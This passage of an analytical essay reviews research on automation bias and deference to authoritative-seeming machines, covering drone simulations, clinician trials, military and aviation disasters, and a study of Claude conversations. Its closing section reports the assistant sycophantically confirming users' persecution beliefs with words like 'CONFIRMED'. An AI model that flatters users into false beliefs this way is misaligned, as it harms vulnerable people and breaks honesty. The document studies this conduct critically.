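Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

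In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 people online changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

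Participants were somewhat selective about when they deferred. If their first answers in the first experiment were as accurate when the machine disagreed as they were overall, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones after a disagreement. They were also more likely to change answers they were unsure of. But because most of their first answers were right, they lost more right answers by switching than they gained.

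Participants should have ignored the robot given its actual reliability, but it is less clear that deferring to it was unreasonable. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process images, and most people would expect a computer to be very good at remembering which symbol appeared on a picture. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but that would have been difficult. Over 12 rounds, a participant who is right 72% of the time would disagree about four times with a robot that is 90% accurate and about six times with one that guesses at random. Six disagreements therefore only roughly double the odds that the robot is guessing, and a participant who doubts his own memory has even weaker evidence.

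Acceptance can therefore be "more than its reliability warrants" in two senses. It can be excessive given how reliable the aid is, or given what the user could have known about the aid. The people who designed or bought the aid can judge its reliability better than a new user can, so acceptance that is excessive only in the first sense is mostly their responsibility.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute participants' changed answers more to trust in the robot's competence than to deference to authority. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and in the second experiment participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. But accepting an answer because its source seems more competent is deference to an epistemic authority. The ratings count against a different explanation, that participants obeyed the robot for reasons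 unrelated to whether it was right. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not vary how competent the robot seemed and participants gave their ratings after the task.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a non-humanoid machine that gave its verdict in a text box and did not react to their choices. This makes the results more relevant to ordinary decision support, which often consists of only a text box.

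### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Participants in the drone experiments had no expertise, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. Doctors have expertise, but they also follow wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time. A real product with a 30% error rate would probably soon lose its credibility,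 so these figures are better evidence of how people respond to a system they trust than of how often they would be misled at work.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, gave doctors more freedom to ignore the advice. It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

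Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed recommendations in three of their six cases scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of all six. If the whole difference in accuracy came from the three flawed cases, these physicians still chose the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of them, despite the flawed advice.

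The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but because no group worked without AI, it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none or how much right advice helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare advice with a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline, while correct advice increased the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". That figure must refer to the odds, unless participants were right less than a tenth of the time on their own. Even so, the benefit of right advice was large, and whether such a system does more harm than good depends on how often it is wrong.

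A later trial suggests that people accept advice more selectively when they are given some sign of which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians. We can't tell from the combined score whether they rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both. They may also have been deferring to the traffic light.

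### Three disasters

Trusting the computer would have saved lives in some of the military and aviation disasters that people often cite as evidence of too much faith in computers.

In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and identified it as an F-14 fighter. The investigators attributed these mistakes largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

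The crew misread correct data. The awkward display that Cummings blamed may well have contributed, but if crew members deferred to anyone, it was to colleagues who called out the wrong altitude trend.

Over Überlingen in southern Germany, an airliner's crew followed a human authority instead of a machine. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued one to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the crew obeyed the controller and kept descending. The cargo pilots followed their system and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

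Germany's air accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on whether to follow the controller or the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had reason to think that the controller came first. He had practical authority over their altitude, but he did not know what the two aircraft's systems had recommended. The systems had coordinated their advice, so it was safe only if neither crew did the opposite. When a machine coordinates several people, one person who overrides it can make it dangerous for the others to follow it. The calculation for a single user with a 90% accurate aid leaves out this risk.

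Of these cases, only the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 resemble excessive deference. The software wrongly classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the operators accepted its classification. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, as well as the British and American jets. Two of those 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly, the same share of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called an unacceptable rate of fratricide. A Patriot also wrongly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

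Patriot operators needed to know how often an object that the software classified as an anti-radiation missile really was one. The software's overall record of picking the right target in nine of 11 engagements may make it seem worth following under time pressure, but it does not show that rate, because it combines results against ballistic missiles, which crews mainly trained to fight, with classifications of other aircraft.

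It is also unclear how the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado could have known better. They had about a minute and little evidence against the classification, so they probably could not have judged when the system was wrong reliably enough to justify overriding it. Holding fire against a real missile could also have done more harm than firing by mistake, because the missile could have killed many of the people at the battery. The Ministry of Defence concluded that waiting would probably have corrected the error, but it would have looked very risky at the time.

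The stronger criticism is that the operators were poorly equipped to judge the computer's recommendations. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that operators had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification systems and the difficulty of combining the Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors. Without better skills and more information to help them judge when the computer was wrong, even sceptical operators' power to veto it offered little protection.

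## Experiments that change only how authoritative the source appears

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment could not show how many wrong directives the students would have followed if the monitor had seemed less expert. The third premise of Cummings's argument depends on that comparison.

In a clean test, researchers would give two groups the same advice and vary only a cue that suggests authority, such as a title, a credential or a confident tone. They would count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

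Many studies measure ratings, such as how much people say they trust a source, or intentions, meaning what people say they would do, instead of behaviour. Ratings and intentions are easier to collect, but they are weaker measures because they can change when behaviour does not.

These experiments are also hard to interpret because credentials are normally evidence of expertise. A patient who gives more weight to a cardiologist's advice than to a first-year student's is being sensible, even if a researcher has lied about which is which. If people follow advice more often when it is falsely attributed to an expert, the label has influenced them, but they have not necessarily judged badly.

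### The same aid described as an expert or a novice

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, came close to changing only how authoritative the source appeared. Students at Old Dominion University looked for enemy soldiers and vehicles in blurred radar images, shown for one second each. On most trials, a computer aid then reported that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures were accurate, since targets appeared in the stated percentage of images at each confidence level. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right.

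Two groups of 40 students used the same software aid but read different descriptions of it. One group read that it was called Super Contrast Detector, that the country's top military research firm had built it and that the Pentagon was using it in the Middle East. The other read that it was called Contrast Detector and came from a small technical college in the Midwest.

When the aid gave advice, students who thought it was the expert system reported a target 58% of the time, compared with 52% for those who thought it was the novice. The expert group also raised more false alarms, reporting a target in 51% of the images that had none, compared with 45% for the novice group. False alarms are the closest measure in this experiment of accepting wrong advice, because the aid's advice was always that a target could be there. The false-alarm figures also include trials without advice, so they may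 understate the effect.

These behavioural results support the premise, but the effect is modest. Based on a rough calculation from the published statistics, the difference in compliance is plausibly between about 1 and 11 percentage points.

The expert description made students readier to say yes but did not detectably lower their scores. Targets were present in half of the images overall, so a student who says yes more often regardless of the image gains about as many correct detections as false alarms. The same readiness would have raised their scores if the aid's suggestions had mostly been right, and lowered them if the suggestions had mostly been wrong.

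Spain judged the students' compliance against a mistaken standard, the probability of a target. By that standard, students should have reported a target 75% of the time when the aid was 75% confident, so the expert group over-complied on the blurriest images, where it reported one 82% of the time. But the students could barely tell whether those images contained a target, and they gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Someone who cannot see the target should say yes every time the aid is 75% confident, because she will then be right 75% of the time. If she says yes at random on 75% of those trials, she will be right only 62.5% of the time. The expert group's 82% was therefore closer to the best strategy than 75% would have been. When the aid was 25% confident, the best strategy was never to say yes, so any extra compliance was a real mistake.

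The experiment's main weakness is that the descriptions differed in how accurate they said the aid was, as well as in the status they gave it. The novice group read that the aid's algorithms were "relatively ineffective" and that its accuracy fell below the military standard, while the expert group read that the algorithms were highly effective. Students who believed these claims had good reason to treat the two aids differently. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a prestigious origin from the effect of being told that the software works.

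The stated confidence affected the students much more than the description did. They reported a target 36% of the time when the aid's stated confidence was 25%, and 75% of the time when it was 75%. This is reassuring, because only the confidence figures were informative.

### How long a label lasts

An earlier paper, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann's *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems* (2007), suggests that an expert label can backfire. According to Spain's account, participants screened 200 pieces of luggage with advice from either a human or an automated adviser. The researchers described the adviser as an expert or a novice, and its advice was right 70% or 90% of the time.

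When the automated adviser was right 70% of the time, participants initially complied more if it was labeled an expert than if it was labeled a novice. As they learned how often it was wrong, this difference faded and eventually reversed. They also thought the novice was more reliable than the equally accurate expert. At 90% accuracy, they thought the expert was more reliable. They seem to have judged each adviser against what its label led them to expect, so errors counted more heavily against the expert.

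Spain also describes an experiment by Mayer (2008), in which people managed a simulated warehouse with an automated system. A written description led them to expect the system to perform either well or poorly. Those who expected it to perform well depended on it more, but only in the first session.

Spain predicted a similar decline in compliance with his expert system but did not find the pattern he expected. Students in both groups complied less as the experiment went on, whichever description they had read. The difference in their trust did shrink, with the expert group scoring 1.18 points higher on a seven-point questionnaire before the task and 0.47 points higher after using the aid.

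In all three experiments, participants used the aid repeatedly and could learn how good it was, which should have helped them judge it by its performance rather than its label. In Spain's experiment, they got feedback after every trial. Many real decisions don't offer this practice or feedback. A Patriot crew may fire only once in a career, and a doctor may never learn whether a program was right about a patient she sent home. An expert label probably matters most when users are new to a system or rarely find out that it was wrong.

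### Two advisers with different pedigrees

*Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on how people choose between a person and a machine that disagree. Participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with insurgents and roadside bombs, with advice from both a human and an automated adviser. The researchers varied how expert each adviser appeared by changing its description. They measured which adviser participants relied on and how much they trusted each.

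Participants tended to trust the human adviser more, and favored the automated one only when it appeared far more expert. A credential can therefore overcome a preference for people, but the difference in expertise may have to be large. The finding is less useful for judging whether people accept machine advice too readily, since following the better-qualified adviser may be wise.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, found that changing only the descriptions of a human and an algorithm could produce either algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion. Differences in how competent the two seemed helped to explain the results. Earlier studies of aversion and appreciation may also have disagreed because one researcher's "algorithm" sounded much more capable than another's. Researchers comparing a human with a machine can therefore measure the difference between two descriptions without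 intending to.

### A doctor's picture on a health app

An interface can seem expert without any claim about its accuracy. Pak, Fink and colleagues tested this with a picture in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (2012). They asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had type 2 diabetes, to imagine that they had recently been diagnosed with it. Each participant answered 30 multiple-choice questions about managing the disease.

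A third of the participants worked alone. The others had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each of the 30 questions and was wrong on ten. Half of those with the app saw a picture of gears beside the suggestion, and the other half saw a picture of a smiling young female doctor. The advice was identical, and the researchers told everyone with the app that it was not always reliable.

Participants could agree with the app, disagree with it, or first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds. Each response received a score from 1 for immediate disagreement to 4 for immediate agreement. The doctor's picture raised the average score from 2.98 to 3.29 among the students and from 3.09 to 3.34 among the older adults. Increases of this size would result if participants switched from immediate disagreement to immediate agreement on about three questions out of 30.

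Trust ratings followed a different pattern. Students who saw the doctor rated their trust at 5.40 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for those who saw the gears. Older adults' ratings were 5.12 with the doctor and 5.20 with the gears. The picture seems to have changed what the older participants did without changing how much they said they trusted the app, so ratings alone would have missed its effect on them.

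We can't tell as easily whether the participants who saw the doctor depended on the app too much, because Pak and colleagues did not report agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions. Participants with the doctor's picture answered about 65% of the questions correctly and those with the gears about 63%, not a reliable difference. Someone who always agreed with the app would have got 67%, while participants without the app got 49% to 54%. Most of these people would have done no worse by deferring completely, so the extra dependence was probably harmless on average, though it might have done harm if the app had been less accurate.

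The picture added a human face as well as a medical role, so people may have been more agreeable because someone was smiling at them. Yee and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis of 25 studies, which Pak and colleagues discuss, found that adding a face to an interface had a small effect on people's ratings and a smaller one on their performance. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would need to show the same woman with the same smile, once in a white coat and once in ordinary clothes. Pak and colleagues suggest that a more doctor-like figure might have a stronger effect, but they did not test one.

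### Identical advice from a person or a machine

Experiments can also vary the source by attributing identical advice to either a human or an AI. This is an imperfect test of authority because people may think the two also differ in accountability, kindness or knowledge of the patient.

In the strongest experiment of this kind, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 265 physicians, about half of whom were radiologists. Some of the advice was wrong. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. The physicians rated the quality of the advice and made their own diagnoses.

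Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the other physicians, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried, so the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI apparently did little to protect them from its mistakes.

This experiment meets most of the requirements for a clean test, and its result goes against the idea that the label on advice determines how much harm it does. However, both labels named a source that a physician might reasonably take seriously. Without a third group whose advice was labeled as, say, a medical student's, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have rejected more of the wrong advice from a less authoritative source. The content of the advice may also have influenced them, since a plausible wrong diagnosis can direct attention to the wrong part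 of an image.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, used a much larger sample but measured only opinions. They showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" supposedly trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not built for clinical use. The conversations were about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to preserve fertility.

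For the first two conversations, participants rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. They were also slightly more inclined to say that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice, at 3.36 on a four-point scale compared with 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The ratings for the AI nurse and ChatGPT did not differ detectably on either measure.

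The comparison between the two AI sources is more relevant to Cummings's concern, because designers can easily give a program a professional title. In this comparison, the title and the claim of medical training did not give the AI nurse an overall advantage. One reason may be that ChatGPT is famous, while the AI nurse was unknown. A fairer comparison would have used an unfamiliar general-purpose chatbot.

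The title may have had a different effect on people who distrust doctors. Landrum and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with several statements, including one that they understood their own health better than most doctors do. The more strongly people agreed, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, though the correlation was only 0.18. There was no such relationship for ChatGPT, and for the human nurse it was slightly negative but too weak to distinguish from chance. These people may have wanted medical expertise from a source outside the medical establishment, but the researchers had planned this analysis as exploratory.

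The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Participants rated advice as more credible when it matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, than when it contradicted them, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux. The difference was larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. All of the advice was meant to be medically accurate, so the study can't show whether a title makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. It does suggest that many people compare advice with their own beliefs even when a nurse gives it.

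The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source. That makes sense in an experiment on sources, but people using a real website may never notice the label, so labels are likely to have a weaker effect outside the study.

### When trust falls and intentions do not

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance* (2026), Sartore and Signori studied what people said they would do themselves. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either a mammogram or psychotherapy. For some, the message came from a human doctor or psychotherapist, and for others from a lifelike avatar of the same woman, clearly identified as an artificial intelligence assistant. The text for each service was identical in both versions.

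The women rated the human's trustworthiness at 5.73 out of 7 and the AI's at 5.08. They also thought the AI's message was a little less accurate. But they were about equally likely to say they would book an appointment, look for more information or recommend the service, with average scores of 4.72 for the human and 4.82 for the AI.

Sartore and Signori conclude that the source had no effect on what women intended to do. The averages suggest that any overall penalty for the AI was small, probably no more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. However, the effect of the source differed between mammograms and psychotherapy, so if the overall difference was close to zero, the AI probably did slightly better than the human on one topic and slightly worse on the other. The published averages do not show which. The result is better described as two small effects that cancelled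 out than as no effect, though the difference between the topics could be due to chance.

The researchers think the women focused on the message because so much was at stake. A simpler explanation is that most women over 40 have already heard that they should have mammograms. They may have decided whether to have one long before taking part, leaving little for either source to change. The experiment had no low-stakes message for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

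Sartore and Signori cite a contrasting 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which AI avatars promoting cancer screening produced weaker intentions to get screened than human presenters did. Sartore and Signori attribute the difference between the two studies' results to their own clear disclosure that the avatar was artificial, but the studies probably differed in other ways. Neither result shows how many people would book an appointment.

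### Confident wording and disclaimers

A chatbot can sound authoritative without a title or a picture. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger and colleagues (2024) report an online study with 594 participants. They varied how authoritatively a mock chatbot expressed itself and whether participants first read a disclaimer about possible errors. The authoritative style raised trust, but the disclaimers did not lower it.

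The result is about trust ratings, and a warning could conceivably make people more careful without making them less trusting. Still, a general disclaimer would plausibly do little, because it does not identify which answers are wrong and many users already know that chatbots make mistakes. The confident tone, on the other hand, accompanies every answer. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes towards the subject of the conversation afterwards, though this correlation does not establish that the style changed anyone's mind.

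Participants in the behavioural experiments also made mistakes despite being warned. Skitka's students knew that their monitor was not completely reliable, and Pak's participants who had the app knew the same about it. But neither experiment included a group that used the same aid without a warning, so the warnings may have prevented some errors.

A specific expression of doubt seems to work better. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person phrases such as the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and were correct more often. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. This result is among the best evidence that tone affects behaviour. Impersonal wording, such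 as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Confidence can also be shown as a number. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, the experiment on network faults described earlier, people accepted more wrong diagnoses when the computer displayed a higher confidence figure. Acceptance of wrong diagnoses is the right outcome to measure in a clean test because it shows how people respond to wrong advice.

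However, confidence is an unusual authority cue because, when accurate, it also conveys information about the advice. People who respond to it are therefore not necessarily deferring blindly.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, suggest that fluent and thorough wording can be persuasive even when readers don't know who wrote it. They gave 300 people without medical training answers to health questions, some written by doctors and others by a language model. Physicians had rated the AI answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. On average, they considered even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and were about as likely to say they would follow them.

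Participants did not know the source of the answers, so a title or label cannot explain why they accepted the low-accuracy ones. The wording is the most obvious explanation, but the experiment did not vary it separately. The AI's answers differed from the doctors' in content as well as style, and they may have been longer or more complete. Participants might also have been responding to reasons that sounded good, which is closer to persuasion than to authority. They reported what they would do, so the study measured intentions rather than behaviour.

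### Scientific and friendly personas

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, varied a chatbot's whole manner. Their 57 participants read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. In one version, the chatbot used technical terms and statistics and attributed its claims to scientific studies. In the other, it was informal, with emojis and jokes. Both versions made the same factual claims, including a deliberate error in one of the chatbot's three replies. Each reply also included two links to pages with correct information.

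A separate group had confirmed that the scientific version seemed more expert. When asked to choose a role for the chatbot, they picked "health expert" in 28 of 42 answers for the scientific version and 11 of 44 for the friendly one. But the scientific persona had no detectable effect on how often participants agreed with the chatbot, how many of the three true-or-false questions they answered correctly or how much they trusted it. On average, participants rated the two versions almost equally competent.

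The design is one of the closest to a clean test because it combines identical facts, a credible difference in apparent expertise and a known error. But the experiment was small. Each participant saw only one false statement, and each group had fewer than 30 people, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points or more in how many accepted the statement. It could not have reliably detected an effect as large as the one Spain found.

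Degachi and colleagues report that people with the friendly chatbot opened the source pages more often, which could mean that scientific language discouraged checking. This finding is fragile. Two thirds of the participants clicked on no links, while four opened source pages more than 20 times. The researchers used a statistical method that assumes the variance of such counts is about equal to their mean, but here it was about 16 times the mean, which makes chance differences look far more certain than they are. There was also no clear overall difference in how many separate links people clicked.

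When participants explained their answers, they mainly cited what the chatbot had told them in more than 40 of about 170 cases, which looks like deference. More often, they repeated a fact about coffee without naming a source, though many of those facts presumably came from the chatbot too. People may stop thinking of a claim as something they accepted on authority once they have absorbed it.

Appeals to outside authority can also make a chatbot seem less capable. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luce Lupetti and colleagues in which users were less likely to describe a health chatbot as competent when it referred to healthcare professionals at a local hospital. Users may have seen the chatbot as the professionals' assistant, so that mentioning them emphasised that it was not an expert itself. The study measured users' impressions, not whether they followed the advice.

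### Which cues have changed behaviour

The table separates behaviour from ratings and intentions.

| Cue | Design | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or novice description (Spain) | Same aid, but the descriptions made claims about accuracy | Behaviour | 58% compliance for the expert, 52% for the novice; more false alarms for the expert |
| Expert or novice description (Madhavan and Wiegmann) | Same accuracy, with 200 trials | Behaviour | Expert followed more at first and less by the end, when the aid was 70% accurate |
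| Description of two rival advisers (Pearson and colleagues) | A human and an automated adviser together | Behaviour and ratings | More trust in the human unless the machine seemed far more expert |
| Picture of a doctor or gears (Pak and colleagues) | Same advice, one third of it wrong | Behaviour and ratings | More dependence on the app with the doctor; no clear change in accuracy |
| AI or human label (Gaube and colleagues) | Same advice for physicians, some of it wrong | Behaviour and ratings | Wrong advice did harm under both labels; radiologists rated the AI's advice lower |
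| Nurse, AI nurse or ChatGPT (Landrum and colleagues) | Same advice, none of it meant to be medically wrong | Ratings | Human nurse rated higher; AI nurse no better than ChatGPT |
| Clinician or disclosed AI avatar (Sartore and Signori) | Same recommendation | Ratings and intentions | Less trust in the AI; no overall difference in intentions |
| Authoritative style and disclaimers (Metzger and colleagues) | Mock chatbot | Ratings | Style raised trust; disclaimers did not lower it |
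| First-person expressions of doubt (Kim and colleagues) | Medical questions with AI answers | Behaviour | Less agreement and more correct answers |
| Displayed confidence (*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*) | Automated diagnoses of network faults | Behaviour | More wrong diagnoses accepted at higher confidence |
| Fluent wording without a label (Shekar and colleagues) | Different answers from doctors and an AI | Ratings and intentions | Inaccurate AI answers trusted about as much as doctors' answers |
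| Scientific or friendly persona (Degachi and colleagues) | Same facts, one of three replies wrong | Behaviour and ratings | No detectable difference in agreement, accuracy or trust |

Describing an aid as an expert, showing a picture of a doctor, and expressing confidence or doubt have each changed behaviour in these experiments. The evidence that these cues made people accept more wrong advice is strongest for expressions of confidence, followed by the expert description. Nobody has published the figures needed to determine whether the doctor's picture had this effect.

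Each of these cues changed something besides authority. The expert descriptions included claims about accuracy, the doctor had a friendly face, and expressions of confidence indicated how likely the advice was to be right. The labels identifying the source as a person or a machine affected ratings more clearly than intentions or diagnoses. Perceived authority can plausibly increase acceptance of bad advice, but the measured effects of titles and appearances are small, and experience with the system can gradually eliminate or even reverse them.

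## Authority that users give to conversational assistants

In experiments on titles, pictures and tone, the researcher decides how authoritative a machine appears, much as a designer does for a real product. With conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the user has some of that control. A doctor cannot tell a program that estimates her patient's risk of death to be her mentor, but someone chatting with Claude can call it "Sensei", ask it what to do with his life, and rephrase the question until he likes the answer. The assistant can play along, decline the role, or answer the question and ignore the title.

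An open-ended conversation also has no fixed subject. According to Raz, a source can be a legitimate authority on one matter and not on another. That limit is obvious when a program does only one thing. But an assistant will explain a drug interaction and then, in the same confident tone, advise the same person on whether to leave her husband. If the first answer was good, she may give the second more weight than it deserves.

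### Authority projection in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find out how often an assistant might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make these outcomes more likely: emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, personal vulnerability and authority projection, which means treating the assistant as a source of superior or definitive guidance.

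Only software read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233, or about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. The table gives the levels of authority projection, with frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

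| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, disagreeing freely | | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | Now and then as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" | About 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgment than the user | "you know better than me" | About 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | About 1 in 3,900 |

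Authority projection was the rarest of the four conditions at the severe level, where vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Yet severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate, while on every other measure the severe level was the rarest. This is possibly because the severe level captures a separate kind of behaviour. Many users in this group called the assistant "Master" and themselves its servant or dog. The summary of the group also mentions creative roleplay, pet-play, and 15 to 20 cases with comments like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the assistant's replies. Some of these people were presumably playing or joking.

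Among 539 conversations sorted by the role the user had given the assistant, the most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. Some users made the assistant their owner or master. Smaller numbers addressed it as a god, or as a parent or partner, with names like "Lord" and "Daddy". The second most common category consisted of classifier mistakes, in which users had actually placed themselves above the assistant, for instance by requiring it to call them "Master".

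The researchers checked Opus's ratings against those of one human, who rated 50 conversations on all seven measures. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a rater who marked everything "mild" would do so except when the human chose "severe". The check was also too small to show how well Opus identifies severe authority projection, which is rare. If Opus wrongly gave the top rating to only 1 in 8,000 ordinary conversations, about half of its "severe" ratings would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations would almost certainly miss this.

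A larger problem for Cummings's argument is that the measure depends on what users write. Someone who asks for the right dose of a drug and then takes the tablets has deferred about as fully as anyone can, but may have typed nothing to show it. People seldom announce that they are deferring to a source they take for granted. The mild category, which includes remarks about the assistant being the expert, is probably closest to what Cummings had in mind. Its rate of 1 in 175 is best read as how often people express such a view, which could be far less often than they hold it.

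### Signs that users had acted

The researchers also searched the conversations for evidence that harm had already occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In about 1 in 5,600, users had done things that seemed to go against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

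Among conversations that Opus had rated as at least moderately risky, the share with signs of actual harm rose with each level of authority that users projected onto the assistant. Of the four conditions, authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations with these signs.

This association is consistent with perceived authority leading people to act on bad advice, but there are other possible explanations. A crisis may make someone both rely heavily on the assistant and act rashly. A user may start calling the assistant his mentor only after acting on its advice and liking the result. Long, personal conversations also give people more chances to express deference and to report what they did next, so length alone could produce some of the association. And because the same model rated everything, rating a conversation as troubling on one measure may have raised its ratings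 on the others.

Some of the measures overlap by definition, too. Authority projection was also associated with a higher risk of distorted value judgments, but the rating guide's example of severe risk there is a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance", which would itself count as authority projection. The link with signs of harm is more informative because those signs include events outside the conversation, such as sending a message. Regret is still imperfect evidence, since people can regret a sensible message that got an angry reply. The researchers think their rates of actual harm are probably too low because users who never come back to complain leave no sign.

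The study covers one company's product in a single week. Other assistants behave differently and have different users, and newer versions of Claude may behave differently too. Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

### Borrowing authority for one's own opinion

In many of the worst conversations in the Claude study, users kept their own opinions rather than deferring to Claude. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them. Users who suspected that colleagues or the government were persecuting them asked "am I crazy?", and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". They treated each reply as proof and moved on to a more elaborate theory.

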